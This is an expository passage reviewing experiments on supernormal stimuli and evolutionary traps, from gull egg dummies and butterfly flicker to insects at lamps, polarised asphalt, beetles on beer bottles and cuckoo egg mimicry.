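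Popular accounts tend to choose more striking examples. The Scientist describes birds that lay small, pale blue, grey-speckled eggs but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummies with black polka dots. Such dummies would not work well on herring gulls, which prefer small speckles and rank blue among their least favoured egg colours.

The University of Groningen summarises Baerends's work differently, saying that gulls care little about an egg's dots or colour and respond to its shape and size. This agrees with Tinbergen and Booy's findings but not with the monograph's ranking of colours. The difference may come from the type of test. The university describes students replacing the real eggs in a nest with fakes and watching the response, which measures whether a gull will accept an egg. A test in which the gull chooses between two dummies can reveal a preference even when the gull would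 accept either.

Gulls also learned during the experiments. After incubating an unusual dummy, they preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless doing so conflicted with a strong spontaneous preference. A gull's choices late in a long series of tests may therefore partly reflect the dummies it had already sat on.

### How separate cues add up

Baerends and Drent concluded that size, shape, colour and speckling each contribute separately to a dummy's attractiveness, and that the contributions add up. Alfred Seitz had already found in 1940 that the strength of a cichlid fish's response depended on how many relevant cues were present, not on which ones. Tinbergen translated Seitz's term for this as the "rule of heterogeneous summation".

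Counting choices is not enough to show that each cue adds a fixed amount to an egg's appeal. If gulls already retrieve a large dummy in 95% of trials, adding speckles can raise the figure by only five percentage points, however strongly gulls prefer them. Baerends and Drent avoided this problem by measuring the other cues against size. Suppose a plain brown dummy has to be 10% longer than a speckled brown one before gulls retrieve the two equally often. Speckling then has the same effect as a 10% increase in length. If the same 10% also balances a plain green dummy against a speckled green one, speckling has the same effect on both backgrounds. If gulls were looking for a particular combination, such as dark speckles on brown, the effect of speckling would depend on the background colour.

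This test can show that the cues are separate and that a surplus in one makes up for a shortage in another. It cannot show whether the gull adds the values of the cues or multiplies them, because a gull that multiplied them would make the same choices as one that added their logarithms, as long as no value was zero.

A calculation with invented values shows how a model that is wrong in every respect can outscore a real egg. Suppose a real egg scores 10 for size and 4 each for shape, colour and speckling, for a total of 22. A plain yellow cylinder might score 1 for shape, 2 for colour and 0 for speckling. If the size score is proportional to length, a cylinder twice as long as a real egg scores 20 for size and 23 in total, so its excess size outweighs its other errors. Fear of so large an object might reverse the result in a real gull. An animal that rejected any egg with even one wrong feature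 could not be exploited in this way, and hosts of brood parasites come closer to doing this than gulls do.

Delius points out that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are not under selection to recognise their eggs precisely. He was surprised only that preferences with so little purpose should be so definite. Noble and Lehrman, in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, note that seabirds differ remarkably in this ability. Tinbergen had concluded in 1936 that terns returning to the nest rely on cues from their eggs much more than herring gulls or ringed plovers do. A tern might therefore reject a giant egg that a gull would accept.

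Because cues add up, experimenters can also overlook one. The red belly of a male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, attracts females. But the biologist Michael Leiner found that females would still mate under light that hid the red, and he concluded that the colour had no function. Tinbergen explained the result with a threshold. Suppose a female responds when her internal motivation and the external cues add up to at least 10, and the male's dance is worth 4 and his red belly 3. A female with a motivation of 7 reaches 14 with the red and 11 without it, so she responds either way. A female with a motivation of 5 reaches 12 with the red and 9 without it, so she responds only if she can see it. Tinbergen therefore advised comparing two models that differ in one cue, using moderately motivated animals. The same reasoning could explain why he and Booy found that most egg colours worked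 equally well, if their gulls were motivated enough to brood anything egg-shaped.

Some cues are relations between parts, so they cannot be added separately. Male sticklebacks attack a model with a red belly much more than one with a red back. Begging nestling thrushes stretch towards the part of a cardboard parent that they treat as its head. Tinbergen and Kuenen gave them models with two heads, one 1 centimetre across and the other 3 centimetres. The nestlings aimed at the smaller head on a 4-centimetre body and at the larger head on an 8-centimetre body, so a larger head was not always more effective.

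Exaggerating the stimulus for one response also does not make up for a missing stimulus for the next, so an exploit that depends on a sequence of behaviour needs a convincing stimulus at every step. The bee-hunting wasp *Philanthus triangulum* will hover downwind of almost any moving object the size of a bee, including a stick on a thread, but it seizes the object only if it smells of honeybee. However attractive a stick's movement is, it cannot substitute for the scent, because the wasp checks the two at different moments. The wasp also seized sticks that Tinbergen had shaken in a tube with freshly killed bees, but it did not sting them, probably because they felt wrong.

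### Butterflies and flickering wings

Some of the clearest evidence for summation comes from the grayling butterfly. Males pursue passing females, and Tinbergen and three colleagues used paper butterflies to study what triggers the pursuit. Dark models drew more males than white ones, fluttering models more than gliding ones, and near models more than distant ones. Painting a white, gliding model dark or making it flutter drew more males, and the two changes worked equally well. The model's hue made no difference, even though the same males preferred yellow and blue when looking for flowers.

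In the 1950s, the zoologist D. B. E. Magnus tested how male silver-washed fritillaries, large orange butterflies of European woods, respond to flicker. Males chase females, whose beating wings make their colours flicker. Magnus showed males rotating cylinders with orange and dark stripes. Turning a cylinder faster sped up the flicker without changing the colours. Males approached more often as the flicker sped up, even far beyond the rate that any flying female produces. The increase stopped only near the point where a butterfly's eye can no longer separate one flash from the next.

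The cylinder was not shaped like a butterfly, but it drew a stronger response because it exaggerated one cue, flicker. The calculation about gulls gave a similar result for the yellow cylinder, but here an experimenter measured the effect. The result also fits the theory that responses keep rising when a change adds stimulation, since faster flicker gives the eye more changes per second. The eye limited the response here, whereas fear seems to have limited it in herring gulls.

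### The red patch on the gull's bill

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Their chicks peck at the patch, and the parent then regurgitates food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with natural colours and the other with the patch painted yellow. Two chicks he had taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen then used cardboard heads whose patches differed in colour and position, and textbooks often cite his experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

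In Tinbergen's original data, however, the chicks pecked most at a model with a black patch rather than a red one, according to *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009). Tinbergen had presented the red-patched model more often than any other. He thought that this had put it at a disadvantage, so he later adjusted the data. Repeated showings could have this effect if chicks pecked less each time. For example, if a chick gives a red patch 10, 8, 6 and 4 pecks on four successive showings, the average is 7, and a black patch that gets 9 pecks on its only showing will appear to be the favourite.

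Ten Cate also wrote an essay on how Tinbergen's accounts changed. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reprints the abstract and recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Tinbergen's successive publications drifted further from the original data, until they differed considerably on when and how he had done the experiment and what he had found. Ten Cate considers "expectancy biases", the tendency to see results one expects, as one possible reason. A smaller change of this kind occurred in *De Levende Natuur*, the Dutch magazine that had published the original result in 1948. Some years later, Tinbergen's *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* cited that article for the finding that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects.

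After students on one of his courses suggested repeating Tinbergen's work, ten Cate and colleagues made replicas of the original models and ran two experiments. In the first, they presented the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done. Red was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it declined disproportionately. In the second, they presented all the models equally often, as Tinbergen later claimed to have done. Red now came first, and the other models kept the same order.

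Both the awkward original result and Tinbergen's explanation of it held up. His adjusted figures also came reasonably close to what the second experiment found, but they were still a guess, which he had reported as the outcome of an experiment he never carried out.

The evidence for a supernormal response in gull chicks comes from an experiment on bill shape, since a preference for the natural red patch is not supernormal. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, credits Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) with showing that herring gull chicks pecked more at an extremely long, thin bill than at one of normal shape, and he included such a bill in his own tests for that reason. The two experiments by ten Cate and colleagues tested patches, so they don't affect this result. Arctic terns provide a milder case. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that chicks pecked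 more at a red bill with a black tip than at a plain red one, which is what their parents have in the breeding season. Adult terns have black on their bills in winter, so this stimulus is within the species' natural range, though chicks don't normally see it.

The egg experiments have been repeated less exactly. Baerends and Drent tested the same species as Tinbergen and Booy, with a better method and over many more seasons. They confirmed that gulls accept a wide range of egg-like objects and found that they prefer large ones, but their ranking of colours contradicts the earlier claim that most colours are equivalent. Their procedure would be hard to repeat exactly because it depended on judgement at every step. The preference for oversized eggs is well supported in herring gulls, but the evidence for oystercatchers depends much more on Tinbergen's own brief account. Given the history of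 the red patch, it would be useful to see the original counts.

### The experimenter's part in the result

Tinbergen, Baerends and Magnus all knew which response they wanted to provoke, and they put their models where the animals would be ready to give it. Before building the supernormal gull egg, Baerends and Drent had also ranked sizes, colours and kinds of speckling, which helped them choose effective features. Of the five background colours they tested, only green did better than the gulls' natural brown, and gulls would have attacked an egg with exaggerated redness.

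The experimenters used the results of each test to design the next, which supplied some of the feedback that a parasite gets from its hosts. The supernormal egg is therefore a poor example of what chance produces, even though no rival organism helped make it.

These experiments show that a receiver's response can extend well beyond the natural range, and those on the fritillary show how far. The experiments cannot show how often objects that nobody designed for the purpose would exploit that response. That depends on how many such objects there are, whether they vary in a cue the animal uses, and whether the animal meets them when it is ready to respond. For example, a gull may be willing to brood an egg one and a half times the normal length, but it is unlikely to find one beside its nest outside an experiment.

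## Field studies of lamps, asphalt and beer bottles

Outside experiments, animals encounter many artificial objects that nobody made to attract them. Lamps, asphalt and beer bottles lead insects into harmful mistakes in different ways, though writers often treat them as examples of the same thing. A lamp misdirects a reflex that keeps flying insects upright. Asphalt can exaggerate a cue that aquatic insects use to find water. A beer bottle resembles a female beetle in several respects.

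### Why insects circle lamps

People have used light to trap insects since at least Roman times. Biologists have suggested that insects head for a lamp as they would for a gap in foliage, that they mistake it for the moon and try to steer by it, that its heat attracts them, or that its glare blinds them. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues tested these ideas in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024) by reconstructing flight paths in three dimensions.

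The researchers made 477 field recordings in Costa Rica, which included insects of ten orders (major groups such as beetles or flies), and saw three unusual flight patterns. Some insects orbited the lamp. Some flew away from it, climbed steeply and stalled. Others passed directly over it, flipped upside down and dived to the ground. The 41 recordings with no lamp lit contained three stalls but no orbits or inversions.

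All three patterns follow from the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest part of its surroundings. A flying insect needs to know which way is up, but gravity is hard to sense during fast manoeuvres. The sky is brighter than the ground, even at night, so an insect with its back to the light will usually be level. Its wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, upwards through the back and slightly forwards, so this force tilts when the insect does.

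Suppose an insect flies past a lamp on its left. The reflex rolls its back towards the lamp, so its wings push it partly to the left, and it turns that way. The lamp is still on its left after the turn, so it stays tilted and keeps turning. If the lamp is behind the insect, the reflex tips its head up, and it climbs until it runs out of speed. If the lamp is directly below, the reflex turns the insect upside down, and its wings drive it towards the ground.

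To measure the tilt, Fabian and colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies and moths and flew them in a tent two metres wide. Common darter dragonflies tilted sideways at a median angle of 12 degrees under a lit ceiling and 44 degrees near a lamp. The angle rose from 14 to 48 degrees in yellow underwing moths and from 9 to 31 in atlas moths. The smallest rise, from 20 to 29 degrees, was in migrant hawkers, which are larger dragonflies. The insects also mostly kept their backs towards the lamp, as expected under the theory. On a scale from −1 (directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), each group averaged about 0.8, compared with 0.17 for darters in the dark.

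A bank of this size is enough to keep an insect near a lamp. In a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle *θ*, the radius of the circle is *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, a 12-degree bank gives a radius of 1.9 metres, and a 44-degree bank gives about 40 centimetres. To avoid losing height in the steeper bank, the insect needs 39% more lift than in straight, level flight.

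Insects flew normally when the light came from above. When the researchers shone an ultraviolet lamp down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying above the sheet tumbled and crashed. When they shone it up onto a sheet stretched overhead, insects flew along underneath and did not gather at the lamp. Around a bare lamp, the median flight path was 3.2 times as long as the straight-line distance between its ends, compared with 1.2 times under the overhead sheet.

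Another test distinguished the reflex from steering by the moon. An insect that steered by a lamp as if it were the moon should keep the lamp on the same side. Fabian and colleagues switched off the lamp that an insect was circling and switched on another nearby. The insect then circled the new lamp in 37 recordings, and in 25 of these it reversed direction, which put the light on its other side. The researchers also simulated insects that tilted their backs towards a lamp but otherwise flew normally. Most of these stayed near the lamp, while simulated insects without the tilt flew off.

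### Is a lamp a supernormal stimulus?

In the strict sense, a lamp is not a supernormal stimulus, because a supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural one. An insect near a lamp keeps its back to the brightest region, as it does under the open sky, but that region is now beside or below it. Unlike a giant egg, which is too big wherever it lies, a lamp is outside the natural range mainly in its position. The same ultraviolet lamp is harmless when its light comes from a wide sheet overhead.

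A lamp has to outshine the sky before it can misdirect the reflex, but extra brightness beyond that point may add little. In a field experiment with road lamps, *Reducing the fatal attraction of nocturnal insects* found that dimming conventional lamps to a fifth of their output did not significantly change how many insects they attracted. Shielded lamps that lit only a confined area attracted hardly more insects than unlit ones.

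Fabian and colleagues do not know why insects fail to tilt towards the moon, which is also a small bright light against a darker background. If insects tilt towards a lamp but not towards the moon, they respond more strongly to the lamp than to one natural light. But the reflex evolved to track the whole bright half of the view, and no one has shown that insects tilt more strongly towards a lamp than towards that.

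Other experiments suggest that the reflex is not the only reason insects end up at lamps. In *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023) released wax moths one at a time into a dark box with a lamp at one end. No moth flew straight to the lamp, but moths walked on it more often when it was brighter. A walking moth doesn't need to balance in the air, so this looks like a different kind of attraction. Later in 2024, in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko exposed 428 wild moths of 64 species to brief flashes like those from passing headlights. A flash from one type of cool white LED made both erratic flight and flight towards the light more common. The erratic flight fits the reflex, but the reflex alone does not readily explain the flight towards the light.

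Few insects seem to fly directly to a light. Jägerbrand and colleagues cite a field study in which only 12 of 1,600 insects affected by a light ended up in the trap there, and another in which 4% of moths flew directly to a light. Fabian and colleagues did not test attraction over long distances, but they cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at it. The reflex therefore explains well why insects have trouble leaving a lamp, but they may come near it for more than one reason.

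### Asphalt and the polarisation of water

Sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path, but after reflecting off a smooth horizontal surface it vibrates mostly horizontally. This horizontal polarisation has long been a reliable sign of water. More than 300 species of aquatic insects fly towards horizontally polarised light, according to Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*. Asphalt, glass, dark cars and solar panels also polarise light this way, and eggs laid on them fail to hatch.

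Natural water polarises about 30 to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces commonly polarise 80 to 99%. The figure is lower for water because some light enters it, scatters off mud or particles and comes back out, which dilutes the polarised reflection from the surface. If a pond's surface reflects 4 units of horizontally polarised light and another 4 units of unpolarised light come up from below, the degree of polarisation is 4/8, or 50%. If a black car's paint also reflects 4 polarised units but only half a unit of unpolarised light comes back out, the degree of polarisation is 4/4.5, or 89%.

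Unlike lamps, the surface exaggerates the natural cue, because it polarises light more strongly than water does. But there is less room for exaggeration than there was with Magnus's fritillaries, which responded to flicker far faster than any butterfly's wings produce, because the degree of polarisation cannot exceed 100%. In *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Horváth (2018) put the natural maximum at about 80%, so even a perfect polariser would exceed the darkest natural water by only a quarter.

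Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, studied how lamps and asphalt together trap mayflies at a bridge over the Danube in Hungary. Adults of this species live only a few hours. After mating, females fly upstream, which makes up for the distance eggs and larvae drift downstream, and then lay their eggs on the water. At the bridge, many females flew up to the lamps and later came down onto the road, where they laid their eggs and died. Others landed on the road immediately. The layer of bodies and eggs grew several centimetres thick, and 99% of the bodies were female.

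The researchers separated the two cues by placing a polarised and an unpolarised light of equal intensity above the river. On four evenings, the polarised light attracted on average 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as the unpolarised one. Brightness also attracted them. The researchers used torches to draw hundreds of mayflies away from the bridge lamps, and the layer of bodies was always thickest directly below the lamps. Females kept landing there even after dead mayflies had covered the asphalt and almost eliminated its polarisation.

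Robertson and Horváth found that lamplight could matter more than polarisation. They set out black and white trays of salad oil under three types of lamp beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The black trays polarised 53 to 88% of the light they reflected, and the white trays only 15 to 21%. The trays caught 75,992 insects. Five of the seven aquatic families the researchers analysed were more common in the white trays, although earlier experiments had shown that aquatic insects of the same groups prefer strongly polarised reflections.

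The two results are compatible. Szaz and colleagues kept the brightness equal, and insects preferred the polarised light. White trays reflect more light but polarise it less, so insects in New York had to choose between brightness and polarisation, and most families chose brightness. A different cue can therefore outweigh an exaggerated one, much as a gull's fear of a dummy egg can outweigh the attraction of its extra size.

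Lamp colour also affected the catches. Most aquatic families were caught least often under at least one lamp type, but only non-biting midges seemed to prefer particular colours of polarised light. A surface most strongly polarises the colours that a lamp emits least, so artificial light can separate brightness from polarisation in ways that sunlight rarely does and that insects did not encounter in the past.

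Szaz and colleagues' experiment does not establish that the bridge's asphalt is a "supernormal" cue, as they call it. It compared polarised with unpolarised light, so it shows that mayflies use polarisation, but not that they prefer more of it than a river provides. They describe the asphalt's reflections as more than 20% polarised, which by itself would not distinguish a road from a river. A direct test would compare a surface whose reflections are polarised within the natural range, such as 60%, with one at 95%. The evidence for a supernormal response comes more from the earlier daytime experiments that Robertson and Horváth cite.

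### Most dragonflies ignored the trays

Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues tested dragonflies and damselflies, close relatives that also lay their eggs in or near water. They placed four metal trays half a metre from natural water at each of 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays had a dark green surface that polarised about 80% of visible light, and two had a shiny steel surface that polarised about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry. Polarised light and water ordinarily occur together, so this design tests which one the insects respond to.

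The researchers recorded 136 individuals of 17 species perching, patrolling or fighting at the trays. At every locality, only some of the species present visited the trays, and some dragonflies flew close to them without showing any interest. Two of the four most common visiting species showed no preference for any tray. One damselfly species tended to prefer the green surfaces, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. This species normally perches on green plants, so it may have preferred the colour.

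Almost all the visitors were male. Only six females visited, and the one that the researchers saw laying eggs laid them in the two trays that held water. Females may be choosier because a female that lays on a dry tray loses her eggs, while a male that defends one wastes only time and energy.

The dry trays were also hot, averaging 42 °C, close to the highest temperature local dragonflies can survive. Yet the only insects found dead were seven female water beetles and a water bug, all on the dry steel tray. Since steel polarised light weakly, strong polarisation cannot have drawn them there.

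These results don't show that asphalt is harmless to dragonflies. The trays measured only 51 by 90 centimetres, and a species that looks for large ponds might ignore any tray. Real water was also close by. But an evolutionary trap has to be more attractive than the good alternative, so placing the trays beside water was a suitable test, and most species present did not prefer the trays.

### Beetles on beer bottles

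In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle in Western Australia. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that they then found three more of these squat bottles, known as stubbies, and that two had males on them. They next laid four stubbies on open ground. Two attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in total. Each male stayed until the biologists removed it, one even while ants bit its genitals.

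Females of this beetle are large, shiny and golden brown, with small dimples all over. The stubbies were also shiny and golden brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. The beer did not attract the males, since the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the opening. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* adds that wine-bottle glass of a different brown attracted no beetles, and that the stubbies apparently all came from one South Australian brewery.

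Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottle acts as a supernormal stimulus because it resembles an unusually large, brown and shiny female. The bottle is certainly larger than the beetles, which are only about four centimetres long. But the test offered males only bottles, so it shows just that they will try to mate with one. To show that males prefer bottles to females, an experimenter would have to offer both side by side.

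The match is also less exact than it first appears. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, report an entomologist's observation that males fly to females releasing pheromones, which a bottle doesn't do. Weir (2008), in *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, identifies the species in the bottle study and mentions a male photographed on a piece of orange peel. The photographer Mark Hanlon, in *the males didn't seem to care*, reports that one landed on the red brake light of his car. Orange peel has a dimpled surface but is neither brown nor glassy, and a brake light is the wrong colour. If a male needs only some of the cues, as the additive rule for gulls' eggs suggests, many more objects can fool him.

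### Why an accidental match can look designed

People leave so many kinds of objects outdoors that some, like the bottle, could match a female beetle's colour, gloss and texture by chance. Suppose a male accepts an object only if it passes four independent tests, and one kind of object in 20 passes each test. Then one kind in 160,000 passes all four. If 1,000 kinds of object litter the Australian countryside, the chance that at least one fools a given species is about 0.6%. Australia has an estimated 1,500 species of jewel beetle, according to National Geographic, so litter should fool about nine of them.

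Selective reporting makes the matches look even more impressive. Two biologists wrote a paper after noticing a beetle on a bottle, but few people would write one about a beetle that ignored a bottle, so the literature omits most failures to respond. The Mexican tray experiment is valuable partly because it counted the species that did not respond.

A close match in several independent traits should, in theory, be good evidence that selection shaped an exploit. This reasoning works for an object chosen before anyone knows whether a receiver responds to it, but it is much weaker for a bottle that biologists noticed only because a beetle was already on it. Better evidence would be a match that recurs in different places, with the exploiting object varying as the receivers' cues do. There is no reason to expect this of beer bottles, because their makers supply the same design to regions with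 different beetles.

### How many species each trap affects

Lamps are the least specific of these traps because they exploit the dorsal light response. Any flying insect benefits from knowing which way is up, and the brightest part of the view has indicated this throughout the history of insect flight. This is why Fabian and colleagues saw the same tilt in moths and day-flying dragonflies. In a small tank, honeybees, caddisflies and several families of flies crashed when ultraviolet light came from below. The flies stayed upright over a white LED, so even this trap depends on wavelength.

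Vinegar flies and oleander hawkmoths were exceptions. The flies flew normally over both kinds of light, and three hawkmoths flew over lamps without tilting. But light traps in the field catch oleander hawkmoths, so the moths' response may depend on their condition or on the lamp. The entomologist Avalon Owens says in Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night* that she would like more research on how universal the response is.

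Polarised reflections attract a narrower range of animals, because only those looking for water should use them as a sign of it. In the Hudson experiment, none of the six land-living families differed significantly between black and white trays. The reflections still attract a wide range of unrelated aquatic insects, since water polarises light in much the same way for all of them. How each species responds depends on what other cues it checks.

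Of the three, the beer bottle seems to attract the narrowest range of species. As with orchids that imitate female insects, this specificity comes from the cues the receiver uses to recognize mates, although nothing has improved the bottle's match to those cues.

### Do insects evolve resistance?

Lamps and asphalt do not evolve in response to insects, so an insect lineage that becomes better at avoiding them should keep its advantage. Resisting a cuckoo is harder because the cuckoo can evolve a better egg. Selection can also be severe, since a mayfly that lays on a road loses those eggs and has no second season. Robertson and Horváth point out that, by this reasoning, traps should be short-lived.

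The best-known evidence of resistance comes from the spindle ermine moth. Moths from lit urban areas reportedly evolved a weaker tendency to fly to light. In *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024) found that this weaker tendency came with changes in wing morphology. The moths' flight in general may therefore have changed, not just their response to lamps.

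Such cases are rare so far. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* finds little empirical evidence that organisms have evolved in response to artificial light, despite its many ecological effects. *Coping with light pollution in urban environments* likewise reports that robust evidence of adaptive evolution in cities is limited, and notes that light is hard to separate from other differences between cities and the countryside.

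Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for resistance to polarised light in insects from localities with different numbers of cars, from none in a nature reserve to 257 around a town. They expected insects from places with more cars to be less attracted to the strongly polarising trays, but behaviour barely changed with the number of cars. There was only one locality at each level, so the study could not separate the effect of cars from that of other differences, such as forest cover, which fell from 86% to 5%.

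Researchers offer three explanations. Selection may be weak, because few individuals enter the traps and those that do can often still breed elsewhere. Selection may already have happened, leaving species that avoid the traps. Or dragonflies may still be attracted to polarised light but also check temperature, depth or smell before they settle. If so, they would have been resistant before cars existed, because natural ponds also differ in quality and choosy insects do better.

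How quickly moths evolve to ignore lamps depends heavily on the share that lamps kill before breeding. Suppose 1% of moths carry a mutation that lets them ignore lamps, and lamps kill 2% of the others before they breed. The odds that a moth carries the mutation then grow by a factor of 1/0.98 in each generation, and carriers need about 230 generations to reach half the population. If lamps kill 20%, carriers need only about 21. Many moths have one generation a year, and electric lighting is less than two centuries old. A trap such as a lamp could therefore have killed huge numbers of insects without yet changing their behaviour much.

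Resistance may also have harmful side effects. The dorsal light response keeps insects upright where there are no lamps, so a mutation that weakens it could make them crash in the dark. In the example, a mutation that reduces its carriers' reproduction by 3% would not spread against a trap that kills 2%. Similarly, a female mayfly that ignored polarised light would avoid roads but might also miss the river. Robertson and Horváth warn that if the response to the cue cannot change, a trap can persist even while the population collapses.

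People sometimes change these traps, though usually for reasons unrelated to insects. Cities are replacing older street lamps with broad-spectrum LEDs to save energy, and Robertson and Horváth expect this to spread the problem. KUNC reports, without naming a brewery, that Australian brewers removed the bumps from their bottles to protect the beetles. Scientific American says that nobody had studied whether the bottles affected the beetle population.

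People can also change a lamp because of how insects respond to it, as when they design light traps for pests. Robertson and Horváth describe the same approach in conservation, where LEDs at the water's surface, facing downstream, can draw mayflies away from a bridge so that they lay their eggs in the river.

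## How closely parasitic eggs match host eggs

Unlike lamps and beer bottles, parasitic eggs descend from eggs that hosts accepted. If hosts throw out the worst matches in every generation, parasitic eggs should come to resemble the hosts' own, at least in the features that hosts inspect. Researchers can test this by measuring an egg, comparing it with the others in the nest and seeing whether the host keeps it.

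### Measuring a match

People can't reliably judge by eye how well two eggs match to a bird. Birds have four types of colour-sensitive cone cell, one more than people, and can see ultraviolet light. Researchers therefore measure how much light an eggshell reflects at each wavelength and calculate how strongly that light would stimulate each type of cone. They then use a model of the noise in the cones to convert the difference between two eggs into "just noticeable differences", or JNDs. A bird should be unable to see a difference smaller than 1 JND, even under ideal conditions. Some researchers treat differences of up to 3 JND as hard to see.

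Researchers measure markings from photographs, using software to calculate how large they are, how much they contrast with the background and how they are spread over the shell. The scribbles on prinia eggs are long and thin, so an ordinary measure of marking size misses them. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* instead divided the square of a marking's perimeter by its area. A round spot scores about 12.6 whatever its size, while a line 10 millimetres long and half a millimetre wide scores about 88.

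A program called a classifier can then summarise the match by predicting from the measurements which species laid each egg. If the measurements of host and parasite eggs overlap completely, it can do no better than chance, so accuracy near 50% means a close match.

These measurements do not show whether a host acts on a difference. To find out, researchers put a foreign egg in a nest and check over the next four to six days whether the host has removed it. The egg may be a real parasitic egg, an egg from another nest of the host species or a painted model. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, which used painted resin eggs, notes that birds cannot puncture them and that the paints may not reproduce every colour a bird sees.

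Egg measurements and rejection tests can give different results, as they did for the scribbles. A classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 86% of cuckoo finch eggs and 91% of prinia eggs, and it relied most on the perimeter measure that captures scribbles. Yet painting scribbles onto cuckoo finch eggs did not make prinias reject fewer of them. Each group contained only 13 to 17 eggs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, prinias don't rely on scribbles as heavily as the classifier does. They may not see such fine lines, because birds are typically about ten times less sensitive to contrast than people.

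### Fifty years of cuckoo finch eggs

Prinias are more likely to reject a foreign egg the more its pattern differs in complexity from those of their own clutch. Cuckoo finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs, so both species should evolve more complex patterns, the parasite to match its host and the host to escape its parasite. Dixit and colleagues looked for this increase in complexity in photographs of 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs, laid in one district of southern Zambia between 1970 and 2020. Most of the older eggs came from the 1980s and belonged to a private collection.

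Their complexity score combined six features, including the number of markings and how much the markings varied in size, position and orientation. They weighted the features so that the score best predicted which eggs prinias rejected in earlier experiments. They put the score on a logarithmic scale because prinias respond to proportional differences.

Complexity rose by about 0.5% a year and was 16% higher in the recent eggs (2012 to 2020) than in the older ones (1970 to 2002), but the match barely changed. A classifier using complexity alone correctly identified 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones. The average difference between a random prinia egg and a random cuckoo finch egg fell from 0.46 to 0.42 on the logarithmic scale, which was not a significant change either.

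These numbers are consistent with host eggs evolving away from the parasite's. When Dixit and colleagues compared the two periods, they estimated that prinia eggs were 34% more complex than cuckoo finch eggs. If the difference had started at 34% and the parasite's eggs had become 16% more complex while the host's stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 16%. It did not shrink this way, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that the prinias' eggs moved away about as fast as the parasite's eggs approached. Prinias reject eggs partly for being too simple, so inattentive hosts cannot explain the remaining mismatch in complexity, though they might explain the mismatch in scribbles.

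However, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It had only 34 older cuckoo finch eggs, and the confidence interval for the classifier's result ran from a 10-point loss of fidelity to a 13-point gain. The best estimate also had cuckoo finch eggs gaining complexity 0.4 percentage points a year faster than prinia eggs, and in one version of the analysis its confidence interval only just included zero. The parasite may therefore be catching up slowly.

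The evidence is also correlational, so something else might have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues argue against the obvious candidates. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and a warming climate should favour fewer markings because markings absorb heat. If the old eggs had faded, the software would have detected their faint markings more easily, raising the older scores rather than lowering them. These are good arguments, but a comparison with prinias that cuckoo finches have never parasitised would be more convincing. Complexity also fluctuated over the period instead of rising steadily. It is only one trait, and the match in colour, which prinias also use to recognise foreign eggs, could have changed differently.

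### Individual signatures on host eggs

A parasite can match its host's eggs on average and still fail in most nests, because each host female lays her own type of egg. Suppose host and parasite both lay the same ten types in equal numbers. No classifier could tell the two species' eggs apart, but a parasite that chose nests at random would match only one nest in ten.

The African cuckoo comes close to this situation. Its host in southern Zambia is the fork-tailed drongo, a songbird whose eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. In *When perfection isn't enough* (2023), Lund, Dixit and colleagues found that the average background colours of cuckoo and drongo eggs differed by only 0.12 just-noticeable differences (JND). A classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of the cuckoo eggs and 67% of the drongo eggs. The researchers occasionally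 overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

The team then replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo clutches with an egg from another drongo's nest. The drongos rejected 76 of these, even though the researchers had tried to choose similar eggs. The total difference across five measures of pattern best predicted rejection, slightly better than a model that treated the traits separately. This makes sense when the two species' eggs match on average, because no single trait reliably identifies a parasitic egg.

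Using these results, Lund and colleagues simulated cuckoos laying at random and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When they assumed instead that every drongo and cuckoo laid the average egg of its species, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. So most of the rejection comes from variety among the host's eggs rather than from poor copying.

The cuckoo finch is a worse mimic on average, yet Spottiswoode and Stevens predicted that prinias would reject only about 49% of its eggs if it laid at random. The average match between parasite and host eggs across whole populations is therefore a poor guide to how often an exploit works.

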